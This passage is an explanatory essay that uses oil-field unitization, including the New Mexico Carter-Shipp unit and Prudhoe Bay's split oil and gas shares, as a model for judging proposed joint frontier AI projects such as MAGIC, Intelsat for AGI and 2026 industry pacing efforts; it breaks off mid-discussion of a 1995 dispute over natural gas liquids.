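# Oil-field unitization as a model for a joint frontier AI project

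## What is unitization, and how does one operator end a drilling race?

Unitization is the practice of running a whole oil or gas reservoir as one operation when several parties hold leases over it. The leaseholders hand the work to a single operator and divide the output and costs by agreed percentages, which removes their reason to race each other for the oil. One proposed way out of the race between AI developers is a joint frontier AI project, in which one organisation develops the most capable AI systems for several companies or states that would otherwise compete. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two arrangements, so working out how much of unitization such a project could copy requires drawing on separate literatures about oil contracts and AI governance.

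### The rule of capture

One oil reservoir often lies under many plots of land. In the United States, landowners initially hold the rights to the oil below them and lease those rights to oil companies, so many companies can end up with wells in the same reservoir. The East Texas field had 147 such companies in March 1931. Because the oil moves underground, it is hard to know whose land a given barrel came from.

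American courts dealt with this through the rule of capture, under which oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, wherever it lay before. GEO ExPro's *Who Owns the Oil?* compares this to two straws in one milkshake. In a 1907 case quoted in *The Oil and Gas Addendum*, a Pennsylvania court held that a landowner may put his wells where he likes, "regardless of the interests of others". The neighbour's remedy, according to the National Law Review, is to "go and do likewise" by drilling his own well. The rule is still good law. In January 2020 Pennsylvania's supreme court applied it to fracked shale wells, though it left open a trespass claim where the fractures themselves cross the property line (S&P Global, 2020).

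The economists Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, describe a typical pool as oil squeezed between a layer of gas above and a layer of water below. These layers, together with gas dissolved in the oil, push the oil up a well. Each well creates a zone of low pressure that draws in oil, including oil from under neighbouring land. A company that drills more wells therefore gets a larger share of the field's output, but it also uses up the pressure faster, and every company on the field needs that pressure to get its oil out.

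Once the pressure drops far enough, the dissolved gas comes out of the oil. Gas is lighter and travels faster, so it escapes first and lowers the pressure further. The remaining oil gets thicker, and much of it stays in the rock permanently. Extracting the rest requires pumps, or water or gas forced back down the hole, and both are expensive. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) gives the example of the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, where many leaseholders drilled at once. Between 1947 and 1952, the pressure fell by 46 percent, from 3,122 to 1,675 pounds per square inch, and the gas that came up with each barrel rose from 870 to 1,163 cubic feet.

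Racing also wastes money on unnecessary wells and storage. On the Hendrick field in West Texas, discovered in 1927, companies drilled one well per 10 acres at $57,000 a well. Libecap and Wiggins note in their 1984 article that one well per 80 acres would have drained the reservoir quickly. The companies therefore spent about $456,000 on every 80 acres when $57,000 would have been enough. To hold the oil, they more than doubled the field's storage in the first five months of 1928, to about 11 million barrels, at a cost of $3.8 million. The neighbouring Yates field was richer, but the companies there had agreed to limit production and needed storage for only 783,000 barrels, which cost $274,000.

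A leaseholder who understood all this would still have drilled fast. Many landowners feared that neighbours would drain their oil, so they granted only short leases, which lapsed if no oil was produced soon. But the incentive to drill fast doesn't depend on the lease terms, as a small example shows.

### Two leaseholders over one pool

Suppose companies A and B hold identical leases over one reservoir. Each can go slowly and drill two wells, or race and drill eight. A well costs $1 million and a barrel sells for $10. The reservoir yields 10 million barrels if both go slowly, 8 million if one races and 6 million if both race, because racing lowers the pressure. Each company captures oil in proportion to its number of wells. These numbers are invented.

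| | Oil recovered | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 10 million barrels | $48 million | $48 million |
| A races, B goes slowly | 8 million barrels | $56 million | $14 million |
| A goes slowly, B races | 8 million barrels | $14 million | $56 million |
| Both race | 6 million barrels | $22 million | $22 million |

Whatever B does, A earns $8 million more by racing. It earns $56 million instead of $48 million if B goes slowly, and $22 million instead of $14 million if B races. The same is true for B, so both race, and each earns $22 million when it could have earned $48 million if both had gone slowly. A promise to go slowly doesn't help much, because whoever breaks it first gains $8 million.

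Now suppose A and B form a unit and split the output and costs equally. The operator drills four wells, recovers 10 million barrels, delivers 5 million to each company and bills each $2 million, so each earns $48 million. If the operator drilled six more wells on A's land, the pool would yield only 8 million barrels. A would receive 4 million of them and a bill for $5 million, and its earnings would drop to $35 million. A has no reason to want the extra wells, because they no longer move oil from B to A and only damage a reservoir in which A has a half share.

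The example avoids two problems that arise in practice. The leases are identical, so nobody argues about the split, but real leaseholders can spend years disputing what each lease is worth. Each company also pays the same share of the costs as it receives of the oil. In some real units these shares differ, and the partners quarrel over how to run the field.

Libecap and Wiggins put the general point into a simple model in 1984. A company expands its output until the price of a barrel equals the cost of one more barrel, and that cost has two parts:

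p = C + S × Q × C′

Here p is the price, C the company's average cost per barrel, Q the output of the whole field, S the company's share of that output, and C′ the amount by which one more barrel raises the company's average cost. The last term is the damage the company does to its own remaining production. When S is close to zero, the term vanishes and the company keeps producing until the price barely covers its average cost, because others bear nearly all the damage. As S grows, the company has more reason to hold back. The limiting case is a single operator working for all the owners, who would both gain from an extra well and bear the damage it does.

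In the 1920s and 1930s, companies and states tried capping output instead of unitizing, an approach called prorationing. Every company kept its wells and received a quota. These deals were easier to reach than unitization agreements because nobody had to put a final value on a lease. On the Oklahoma City, Seminole and Hendrick fields, however, a company's quota depended on how many wells it had, so companies competed by drilling more wells. Buying out the other leaseholders would also have put a field under one company, but a buyout raises the same question of price as a unit does, and Libecap and Wiggins found that buyouts were not the general response on the five fields they studied.

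### The parts of a unit

A unit consists of the pooled leases and the contract that governs them. In the United States the contract is usually two documents, while companies elsewhere tend to sign one combined agreement, according to GEO ExPro. A small example is a 360-acre unit in Lea County, New Mexico, whose papers went before the state's oil regulator in 2009.

Chesapeake Operating's *Unit Agreement for the Development and Operation of the Carter-Shipp Strawn Unit* (2009) is the unit's founding document. Two kinds of owner sign it. A working interest owner is a company that may drill on a lease and must pay its share of the costs. A royalty owner, often the landowner, receives a share of the output and pays none of the drilling costs. The agreement includes a map of the land and limits the unit to the layer of rock between 11,298 and 11,522 feet down. A company may still drill for oil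 independently at other depths.

The signatories appoint an operator, here the oil company Chesapeake Exploration, which acts through its agent Chesapeake Operating. Only the operator may produce oil from the reservoir. The companies keep title to their leases and let the operator work them only for the unit's purposes. An operator usually owns leases in the unit too, and as an owner it is a partner like the others. Serving as operator doesn't entitle it to any of the oil. BSEE's *Model Unit Agreement for Development*, a template from the US offshore regulator, states that the operator's delegated right is "not a working interest".

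Next come the participation factors, each partner's percentage of the unit's output and costs. In the New Mexico unit every tract of land first gets a percentage from a formula:

tract's percentage = 0.40 × its share of primary recovery + 0.50 × its share of the original oil in place + 0.10 × its share of the usable wells

Primary recovery is the oil produced before anyone injects water or gas to push out more. A tract with 20 percent of the primary recovery, 30 percent of the original oil and 10 percent of the wells gets 8 + 15 + 1 = 24 percent. A company that owns half of the working interest in that tract has a participation factor of 12 percent, plus whatever it holds in other tracts. Large units on federal land can contain several participating areas, which the partners draw around productive wells as they complete them. Each area has its own set of shares.

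One clause replaces the rule of capture. The oil that the formula allocates to a tract legally counts as produced there, even if the tract's wells produced more or less than that amount, or it has no wells. Ownership no longer depends on where the oil surfaces, so the operator can shut a well on one company's land and turn a well on another's into a water injector without reducing either company's share.

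The other document, the *Unit Operating Agreement, Carter-Shipp Strawn Unit* (2009), is a contract among the working interest owners about running the field. They pay operating expenses in the same percentages as they receive oil. They supervise the operator through representatives who meet and vote, where many other units use a committee. Votes are weighted by participation factor, and an ordinary decision needs 70 percent. The owners choose the recovery method and approve each new well, though it is much harder for them to remove an operator than to reject a well. The operator hires its own staff and handles routine spending, but it needs the owners' consent for any other single expense above $100,000, except in an emergency.

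Much the same terms appear in a model statute that the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, a body of oil-producing US states, has published for states that want to order unitization (IOGCC 1999). They are a defined area, an allocation of the oil, a rule for charging costs, and supervision by owners whose votes match their percentage of the costs.

### Barrels rather than revenue

US units usually divide the oil itself among the partners, though economists often describe a unit as a profit-sharing deal in which the operator sells the oil and the partners split the net revenue. In the New Mexico unit, each working interest owner has a continuing right to collect its oil at a common point in the field and sell it to whomever it likes. If an owner doesn't collect its oil, the operator may buy it or sell it on the owner's behalf, at no less than the market price and under contracts of at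 most a year. The owner can end this arrangement at will. The Rocky Mountain Mineral Law Foundation's *Rocky Mountain Unit Operating Agreement* (1985), a standard form, also has clauses on taking oil in kind.

Tax law is one reason. Oil companies that operate a field together generally regard themselves as co-owners, as *Tax Partnerships for Nontax Professionals* explains, but federal tax law treats the arrangement as a partnership unless they opt out. To opt out, co-owners must reserve the right to take their shares of the output separately, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). They also must not sell the output jointly, according to the May 2025 copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations.

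So the partners share the reservoir, the wells and the costs, but each can sell its own share of the oil to its own customers at its own price, and keep the extra money if it sells well. They can therefore go on competing as refiners and sellers. It is less obvious what partners in an AI project would receive instead of oil, which might be a copy of the model, an amount of computing time or a cash payment.

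### How large are the gains?

The published estimates are large and not very good. Three that recur come from the trade press and the industry's own association, and Libecap and Wiggins collected them in their 1985 article:

- *Oil Weekly* estimated in 1942 and 1943 that early unitization would raise recovery to between two and five times the unrestrained level. This applied to solution gas fields, where dissolved gas drives the oil, and not to oil fields in general.
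- *Oil and Gas Journal* estimated in June 1957 that companies recovered 44 percent of the original oil in fully unitized fields, against 39 percent in partly unitized ones.
- The American Petroleum Institute put the cost of unnecessary wells on the East Texas field alone at over $200 million as of 1937.

The recovery figures differ mostly because they compare different things. *Oil Weekly* compared early unitization with unrestrained competitive drilling, while *Oil and Gas Journal* compared complete units with incomplete ones. Even a difference of five percentage points amounts to 5 million barrels in a reservoir of 100 million, worth over $15 million at the time.

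The Federal Oil Conservation Board was more optimistic in the 1920s. It expected recovery of 85 to 90 percent with controlled withdrawal and only 20 to 25 percent with competitive drilling. If the 1957 estimate is anywhere near right, even fully unitized fields reached only about half of the board's upper figure, which therefore looks too high. IOGCC gives more conservative figures. Primary methods generally recover 10 to 30 percent of the oil and gas in place, and enhanced recovery, such as gas injection, usually adds 30 to 60 percent to that amount, so a field that would have yielded 20 percent yields 26 to 32 percent. Injection drives oil across lease lines, so the owners need to form a unit before they can start.

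Libecap and Wiggins also blame the failure to unitize for the large number of low-output wells in the United States. In 1980 the country had 88 percent of the world's active wells but 14 percent of world oil production. Its average well produced 16 barrels a day, compared with 71 in Canada and 13,124 in Saudi Arabia. The failure to unitize is surely part of the reason, but geology and the age of the fields must explain some of the gap with Saudi Arabia, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

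None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison of similar fields with and without a unit. Given the physics and cases like Hendrick, the benefit of unitization is hard to doubt, but its size is uncertain. Companies still missed most of the gain, since by 1947 they had fully unitized only 12 of some 3,000 American fields.

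## What joint frontier AI projects have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed several joint projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do, though definitions vary. The proposals draw on models from physics, satellites and the stock market. Most leave open at least one of the four questions that largely define an oil unit: what the partners pool, who operates, how they set the shares, and whether each partner stops its independent production.

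### A shared laboratory

Scholars have often suggested CERN or the Manhattan Project as the closest precedent for an international AGI project, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The member states of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, and their physicists use the machines and publish the results.

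A "CERN for AI" along the same lines would pool public money and compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Members would share research, but the arrangement would not stop a member country, or a company based there, from using what it learned to build its own frontier model. Similarly, oil companies that jointly paid for a survey of a reservoir and then drilled separately would know more about the oil but have just as much reason to race for it.

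Some proposals are European, such as the International Center for Future Generations' 2024 report *CERN for AI: The EU's Seat at the Table*. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* describes a wider effort, a Global AGI Agency backed by the UN, the engineers' association IEEE, governments and companies. Its core elements concern cooperation, transparency and democratic accountability, but do not include a rule for dividing costs or profits.

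Forethought doubts that CERN is the right model, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. This matters for the members' shares, because computing time and profit have to be divided among members, while any number of physicists can read the same paper.

### One permitted developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility, set up by treaty, as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would ban training runs elsewhere that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps involved in training a model. Cloud providers would enforce the limit, since they already track the size of training runs, and the states would check on one another. Developers of narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue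 as before. *Taking control* (2023) also describes MAGIC as the world's only AGI project, working under a global cap on compute.

Researchers at the facility would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs that they could prove safe. They would slowly build more capable models only after finding such a proof. If they couldn't find one, they would stop and wait for new evidence.

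MAGIC has one operator and a strict ban on outside work, but it doesn't assign shares to its members. Hausenloy and colleagues want member states to support the project collectively and receive the benefits "equitably", but they give no formula for dividing the costs or the benefits. They expect scientific breakthroughs first, perhaps a cure for cancer. These are easy to share, because passing a discovery on to one more country costs almost nothing. Later, general-purpose systems could automate a large part of the economy and earn enormous profits, but here too Hausenloy and colleagues ask only for equitable distribution. Profits are harder to share because, as with barrels of oil, whatever one member gets the others don't, which is why an oil unit needs a formula.

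The existing AI companies would fare even worse than the states. OpenAI and its competitors would have to stop their frontier work, and the proposal doesn't mention compensating them with a share, as a leaseholder gets in a unit, or with any other payment. MAGIC looks more like a group of governments closing a field to private companies and drilling it themselves than like a unit. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a looser network of fewer than ten coordinated labs that each choose their own scientific direction, but warn that this would make security and control harder. They leave the political feasibility of the moratorium aside.

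### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's own proposal, named after Intelsat, is closer to an oil-field unit. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network and paid member states a return on their investment. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the idea in a draft treaty.

In one proposal, member states would pool money and compute. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop models, which the project would own. It would keep half of its compute in the United States and half in other founding countries.

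The treaty fixes equity shares in advance. The United States gets 52 percent, the other founders share 15 percent, and countries outside the project that accept its rules share 10 percent. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, which helps pay for successive training runs. Founders invest in proportion to their equity and receive profits in proportion to their investment, so costs and returns match, as in the New Mexico unit. Forethought chose the 52 percent for its political feasibility rather than by a formula, since the United States already dominates AI and would probably dominate any alternative too.

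Parts of the proposal differ on how much the members would give up. In the summary, they would ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the longer explanation, they would stop training frontier models for AI research and development. Under the draft treaty, they could still train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the model wasn't acquiring the ability to automate much of AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and the project could change it.

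Forethought's narrower ban is probably the more deliberate one. A research note in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and should promote helpful ones such as forecasting. The New Mexico unit is similarly limited, since its members may drill on their own at other depths. Engineers can measure depth, but Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous AI capabilities from the helpful ones.

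Unlike an oil unit, the project would also spend more than its members would have spent separately. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead of outsiders that it could slow down at crucial moments. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and considers the extra control worth it. Someone who doubts that the project would slow down has much less reason to accept this trade.

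Forethought recommends that democracies other than the United States form a coalition before talks with Washington begin. Countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment. Others could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project, or threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. Forethought admits that many of these demands look unlikely today, and presents them as ways to gain a place in the American-led project. It doesn't say who would operate an Airbus for AGI or how the countries would divide it. It also expects many details of its main proposal to be wrong, and has no plans to continue this line of research.

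### Buying out rivals, or buying shares in them

The United States could also combine its own developers without foreign partners. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) mentions calls for an American "Manhattan project for AI" that would compete with a Chinese one. If the government took over the developers, it would control their staff, compute and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This would end the race between American companies, but the companies would no longer be partners with shares, and foreigners, who are 95.8 percent of the world's population, would have no stake.

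Bostrom would rather have AGI developed by companies in which anyone can invest. In his main example, a firm called AGI Corp sells shares to people and governments worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The American government regulates the firm and commits not to seize it. Some classes of share could carry more votes than others. Each investor's stake depends on how many shares it buys, so nobody needs to negotiate a formula for dividing ownership.

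In this version, AGI Corp could also buy its competitors, and the government would waive the antitrust laws that restrict such deals. This would be like one oil company buying out the other leaseholders. It would be similarly hard to agree on a price, and foreign rivals could keep developing AI.

In another version of Bostrom's model, several companies keep competing and investors can own part of each. Bostrom expects only that foreign ownership might make rivals race with less urgency or on a smaller scale. Suppose a Chinese fund owns 10 percent of an American developer that earns $100 billion by reaching AGI first. The fund receives $10 billion, so China loses less by coming second. But a Chinese project that came first would keep all of its own profits and gain a military advantage, so China would still have good reason to race.

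He sees the present situation as a partial version of his model, and he says he doesn't hold the proposal with very high conviction. Anthropic came closer to the model when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The listing lets more people share in Anthropic's profits, but it doesn't combine the company's work with anyone else's.

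### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise a little like joining a unit. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

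The rival would in effect become the operator, and OpenAI would give up its own competing work. It is unclear what OpenAI would get in return, because the Charter does not promise it a share of the profits, the votes or the finished model. In the two-company oil example, A can stop racing because it receives half of the oil. OpenAI would have to stop for the sake of its mission alone, which is a lot to ask of a company with investors. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI, and no other developer has to make the same promise or accept the help.

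OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which omits the clause. In it Altman, the company's chief executive, says only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it proceeds. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may go too far, since the new statement doesn't withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Even so, a rival would be unwise to rely on a promise that Altman left out.

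### Which designs are pools?

| Design | What members pool | Operator | How members get shares | Do members stop their own frontier work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico oil unit, for comparison | The right to work one layer of rock | Chesapeake | Formula based on recovery, oil in place and wells | Yes, in that layer |
| CERN for AI, if it copies CERN | Public money and compute for research | A joint laboratory | Payments follow national income, and everyone can use the results | No |
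| MAGIC | State support for one facility | The consortium | "Equitably", with no formula | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Intelsat for AGI | Money and compute | One or more hired companies | Fixed equity, with 52 percent for the US | Largely; above 10²⁷ FLOP they need permission |
| Merger of US developers | Everything the developers own | The government or the surviving company | Buyout price or compensation | Yes, but only in the US |
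| Open global investment, several companies | Ownership | Each company separately | Investors buy them | No |
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI's assistance | The rival | None | OpenAI does, nobody else |

Only Forethought's Intelsat for AGI combines pooled resources, agreed shares and a limit on outside work, but its members contribute new money, whereas an oil company contributes a lease it already holds. Developers get no equity for their existing models, staff and methods, although America's lead in AI helps to justify its 52 percent share. A developer that wins the contract can carry on working, while a losing bidder can buy non-voting shares but would have a strong reason to lobby against the project.

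The merger is the next closest to unitization because it puts existing assets under one operator, but it replaces the partners with a single owner. MAGIC would end the race by prohibition. The Charter is a promise by one company. Under the remaining designs, the developers would keep competing but share research or ownership.

### Pacing in 2026

No pooled frontier project appears to exist as of December 2026. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation ran a frontier AI effort and that no national government was publicly known to run one. No announcement since then seems to have changed that. The leading developers have instead discussed pacing, in which each company keeps its own staff, models and customers but improves its most capable models more slowly.

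Pacing is closer to the production quotas that oil companies tried in the 1920s and 1930s than to unitization. Like quotas, it doesn't require anyone to value each company's contribution. But each company still keeps whatever it gains by getting ahead, so it will put more effort into anything the deal leaves out. AI companies that agreed to delay large training runs could work harder on improving the models they already had, much as oil companies drilled extra wells to raise their quotas.

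In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" so that safety measures and independent evaluations could keep up. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as Amodei had proposed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also welcomed the essay. In July he had proposed a US-led standards body similar to the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. These proposals would place separate companies under common rules.

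On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work on safety, monitoring and compliance. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei concedes will make up for part of the delay. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

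Anthropic is delaying alone, like the leaseholder who pumps slowly while the neighbour races. Amodei seems to see the problem, because he wants Congress to make restraint compulsory. His proposed law would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and submit models to outside testing, and it would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic pushes its competitors to race by racing towards superintelligence itself while trying to improve the industry's standards by example.

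Developers have struggled to agree even on much less than a joint project. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations over a binding contract for the two companies to test each other's commercial models. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had failed after reaching the contracts stage. Both accounts follow The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, whose introduction places the idea in "the recent past", so Ehsan's account is more likely to be right.

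Antitrust law makes agreements about pace riskier still. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver. But those talks seemed to concern safety rather than a wider agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require a waiver. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements and doesn't prove that an agreement existed, but it suggests that executives take a legal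 risk when they casually endorse one another's essays.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption, but it covers only the sharing of information about threats such as loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological attacks, and Chinese attempts to take data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors on 17 November whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. A pool would go much further than a slowdown, since its members would stop competing at the frontier. Private developers could hardly form one until the antitrust question is settled, but a government that set up the project by law could settle it in the same law.

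## When do partners agree on how the operator should run things?

Even if a government set up a joint AI project by law, the partners might want different things from the operator. Oil companies face the same problem. A unit can last 20 years or more, and when the owners sign the contract they don't know how the reservoir will behave or what oil will sell for. They can't specify every well in advance, so they usually ask the operator only for its best efforts and give it a lot of freedom. This is safe if all the owners would choose the same plan, and whether they would depends mostly on how they set their shares.

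### The equal-share rule

Each owner's share of the costs should equal its share of the output, and the same share should apply across the whole reservoir. Suppose a plan brings in revenue R and costs K. An owner with a share s of both earns:

s × R − s × K = s × (R − K)

The part in brackets is the profit of the whole unit. An owner with 50 percent earns ten times as much as an owner with 5 percent, but the same plan is best for both. Economists call such an owner a residual claimant because it receives a fixed fraction of what is left after all costs are paid. Any competent owner could then serve as operator and would have reason to choose the plan the others want. In practice the job usually goes to the company with the largest holding, which has the most to lose if the unit does badly.

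The owners stop agreeing once a company's share of the oil differs from its share of the costs. Suppose a company receives 50 percent of the oil but pays only 20 percent of the cost of injection wells. If the wells cost $100 million and produce an extra $60 million of oil, the company would receive $30 million and pay $20 million. It would vote for the wells, although the unit as a whole would lose $40 million.

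Equal shares also spare the owners from renegotiating whenever something changes. If the oil price doubles, the best plan may change, but it changes in the same way for everybody. Owners also have less reason to make threats. A company whose land is essential to the unit could threaten to pull out unless it got a bigger share, but doing so would hurt its own profits and invite others to try the same thing. Such threats seem to be uncommon.

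The rule removes quarrels that come from conflicting interests, but owners with equal shares can still disagree honestly about geology. It also assumes that the output is worth about the same to each owner, which is roughly true of a barrel of oil but may not be true of an AI model.

### What owners actually sign

Economists examined 60 unit operating agreements from the United States and Canada and found that 47 followed the rule. The agreements date from the 1930s to 1992, and the units had between 2 and 113 working interest owners.

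| Type of unit | Contracts | Contracts with equal cost and output shares |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 27 | 27 |
| Divided into production phases | 19 | 19, within each phase |
| Divided into oil and gas areas | 11 | 1 |
| Divided in both ways | 3 | 0 |
| All | 60 | 47 |

Nearly all the exceptions are fields where some companies held mostly oil and others mostly gas. To give everyone a single share, the owners of such a field have to agree how much oil a given amount of gas is worth. This was very hard for decades because many gas markets were local, as there were few long pipelines, and federal price controls kept gas below its market value for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1970s. Owners who couldn't agree often drew a line through the reservoir and created two participating areas. That made the contract easier to sign, but it gave a company one stake in the oil and a different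 stake in the gas.

The contracts are good evidence that owners want equal shares when they can get them, but weaker evidence that equal shares prevent disputes. Regulators' files in Texas and Oklahoma contain few signs of long disputes within units, but owners usually settle disputes through private mediation, which leaves no public record. Companies with similar leases would also find it easier to agree on equal shares, and they would probably have fewer disputes under any contract.

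### Triggers between phases

Units with several phases would also be expected to have trouble, because a company's share often changes when the secondary phase begins. A lease high on the formation may be a good site for production wells in the primary phase, while a lower one may be more useful in the secondary phase, when the operator injects water or gas. Companies whose share will fall have a reason to delay the secondary phase, and those whose share will rise have a reason to hurry it.

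The owners deal with this by agreeing on a trigger when they form the unit. The secondary phase begins once the field has produced a certain amount of oil, or once the gas that comes up with each barrel reaches a certain level. Of the 19 multi-phase contracts, 18 contain such a trigger, and the other may have had one in an attachment that is now missing.

A good trigger for the secondary phase is hard to manipulate. The ratio of gas to oil, for example, tends to rise as a field empties. A company that wanted the phase to start sooner might hold back primary production, but the field would then empty more slowly and the ratio would take longer to rise. If the trigger were instead a fall in daily output, the same company could start the phase early by holding back production.

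The conflicts these triggers had to settle were also fairly small. In five multi-phase units, a company's share differed between phases by an average of 1.04 percentage points. In nine units with separate oil and gas areas, the average difference was 3.41 points. A company with 20 percent of the primary phase and 21 percent of the secondary phase gains $1 million when $100 million of profit moves from the primary phase to the secondary, so it has little reason to dispute the date of the switch. All of the companies also needed the unit to continue, because injection depends on it.

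### Two sets of shares at Prudhoe Bay

Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast, is the largest oil and gas field in North America. Its reservoir is tilted, so most of the gas lies to one side of the oil instead of directly above it. According to *Our resources*, a history by the state regulator, the Alaska Oil and Gas Conservation Commission, the trouble between the companies began with a lease sale in 1965. The companies that became ARCO and Exxon won leases over most of the gas, while BP and others ended up with most of the oil.

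The Prudhoe Bay owners began negotiating a unit in 1969 and finished in 1977, shortly before production started. They couldn't agree on the value of the gas, because no pipeline existed to take it to market. BP argued that it was worth little or nothing, and ARCO and Exxon disagreed. BP's holdings justified about 51 percent of the whole field if the gas was worthless, but only about 32 percent if it was worth as much as the oil. Petroleum News' *40 Years at Prudhoe Bay* (2008) describes negotiators working 15 hours a day, seven days a week, in the last months. The 16 owners finally agreed on a 1,200-page contract that did not give each of them a single share of the whole field.

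The partners instead created an oil area and a gas area. BP got 50.68 percent of the oil area and 13.84 percent of the gas area, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *AOGCC/DNR Unitization Jurisdiction* (1996). ARCO and Exxon each got 21.78 percent of the oil area and 42.56 percent of the gas area. ARCO ran the east of the field and BP ran the west, so each side had an operator to look after its interests. BP and its American partner Sohio also doubted that they had enough staff in the United States to run the whole field.

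An invented plan shows how these shares divided the owners. Suppose it would produce an extra $60 million of oil but lose $100 million of gas. With the shares rounded, the owners would fare as follows:

| Owner | Share of oil area | Share of gas area | Gain from oil | Loss from gas | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 51% | 14% | $30.6m | $14.0m | +$16.6m |
| ARCO | 22% | 42% | $13.2m | $42.0m | −$28.8m |
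| Exxon | 22% | 42% | $13.2m | $42.0m | −$28.8m |
| Others | 5% | 2% | $3.0m | $2.0m | +$1.0m |
| Whole unit | 100% | 100% | $60.0m | $100.0m | −$40.0m |

BP gains $16.6 million from a plan that costs the unit $40 million. The gas owners, ARCO and Exxon, can also profit from a plan that loses the unit money. If a plan gained $60 million of gas and lost $100 million of oil, each would come out $3.2 million ahead.

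ARCO and Exxon could pay BP to drop the first plan. They stand to lose $57.6 million between them, so any payment between $16.6 million and $57.6 million would leave all three companies better off than if the plan went ahead. The Prudhoe Bay owners wrote trades into their contract to balance their interests. James Smith, an economist who studied the field for the regulator in 1997, wrote of a proper unit, "By looking at the unit, each owner would see an image of himself." According to Nelson (2000), *Early trades created two participating areas at Prudhoe*, Smith thought the trades worked at first but had broken down by the mid-1980s. The trades were fixed, while prices, costs and the reservoir kept changing.

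The owners amended their contract at least seven times in the 1980s and 1990s, sometimes because a court, an arbitrator or a state agency made them. Oil production began to fall in 1988, and the decline seems to have started early because the owners failed to agree on who should pay for equipment to handle the growing volume of gas.

### The 1995 dispute

The worst fight was over natural gas liquids, which the operators extracted from the gas that came up with the oil. They could blend the liquids with crude oil and sell them through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, or use them to make an injectant that flushes more oil out of the rock. The gas plant could process only a fixed amount each day, so making more injectant left less liquid to sell. The contract assigned 90 percent of the liquids to the gas area and all the extra oil to the oil area. ARCO and Exxon therefore wanted to sell the liquids,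 and BP wanted to inject them.

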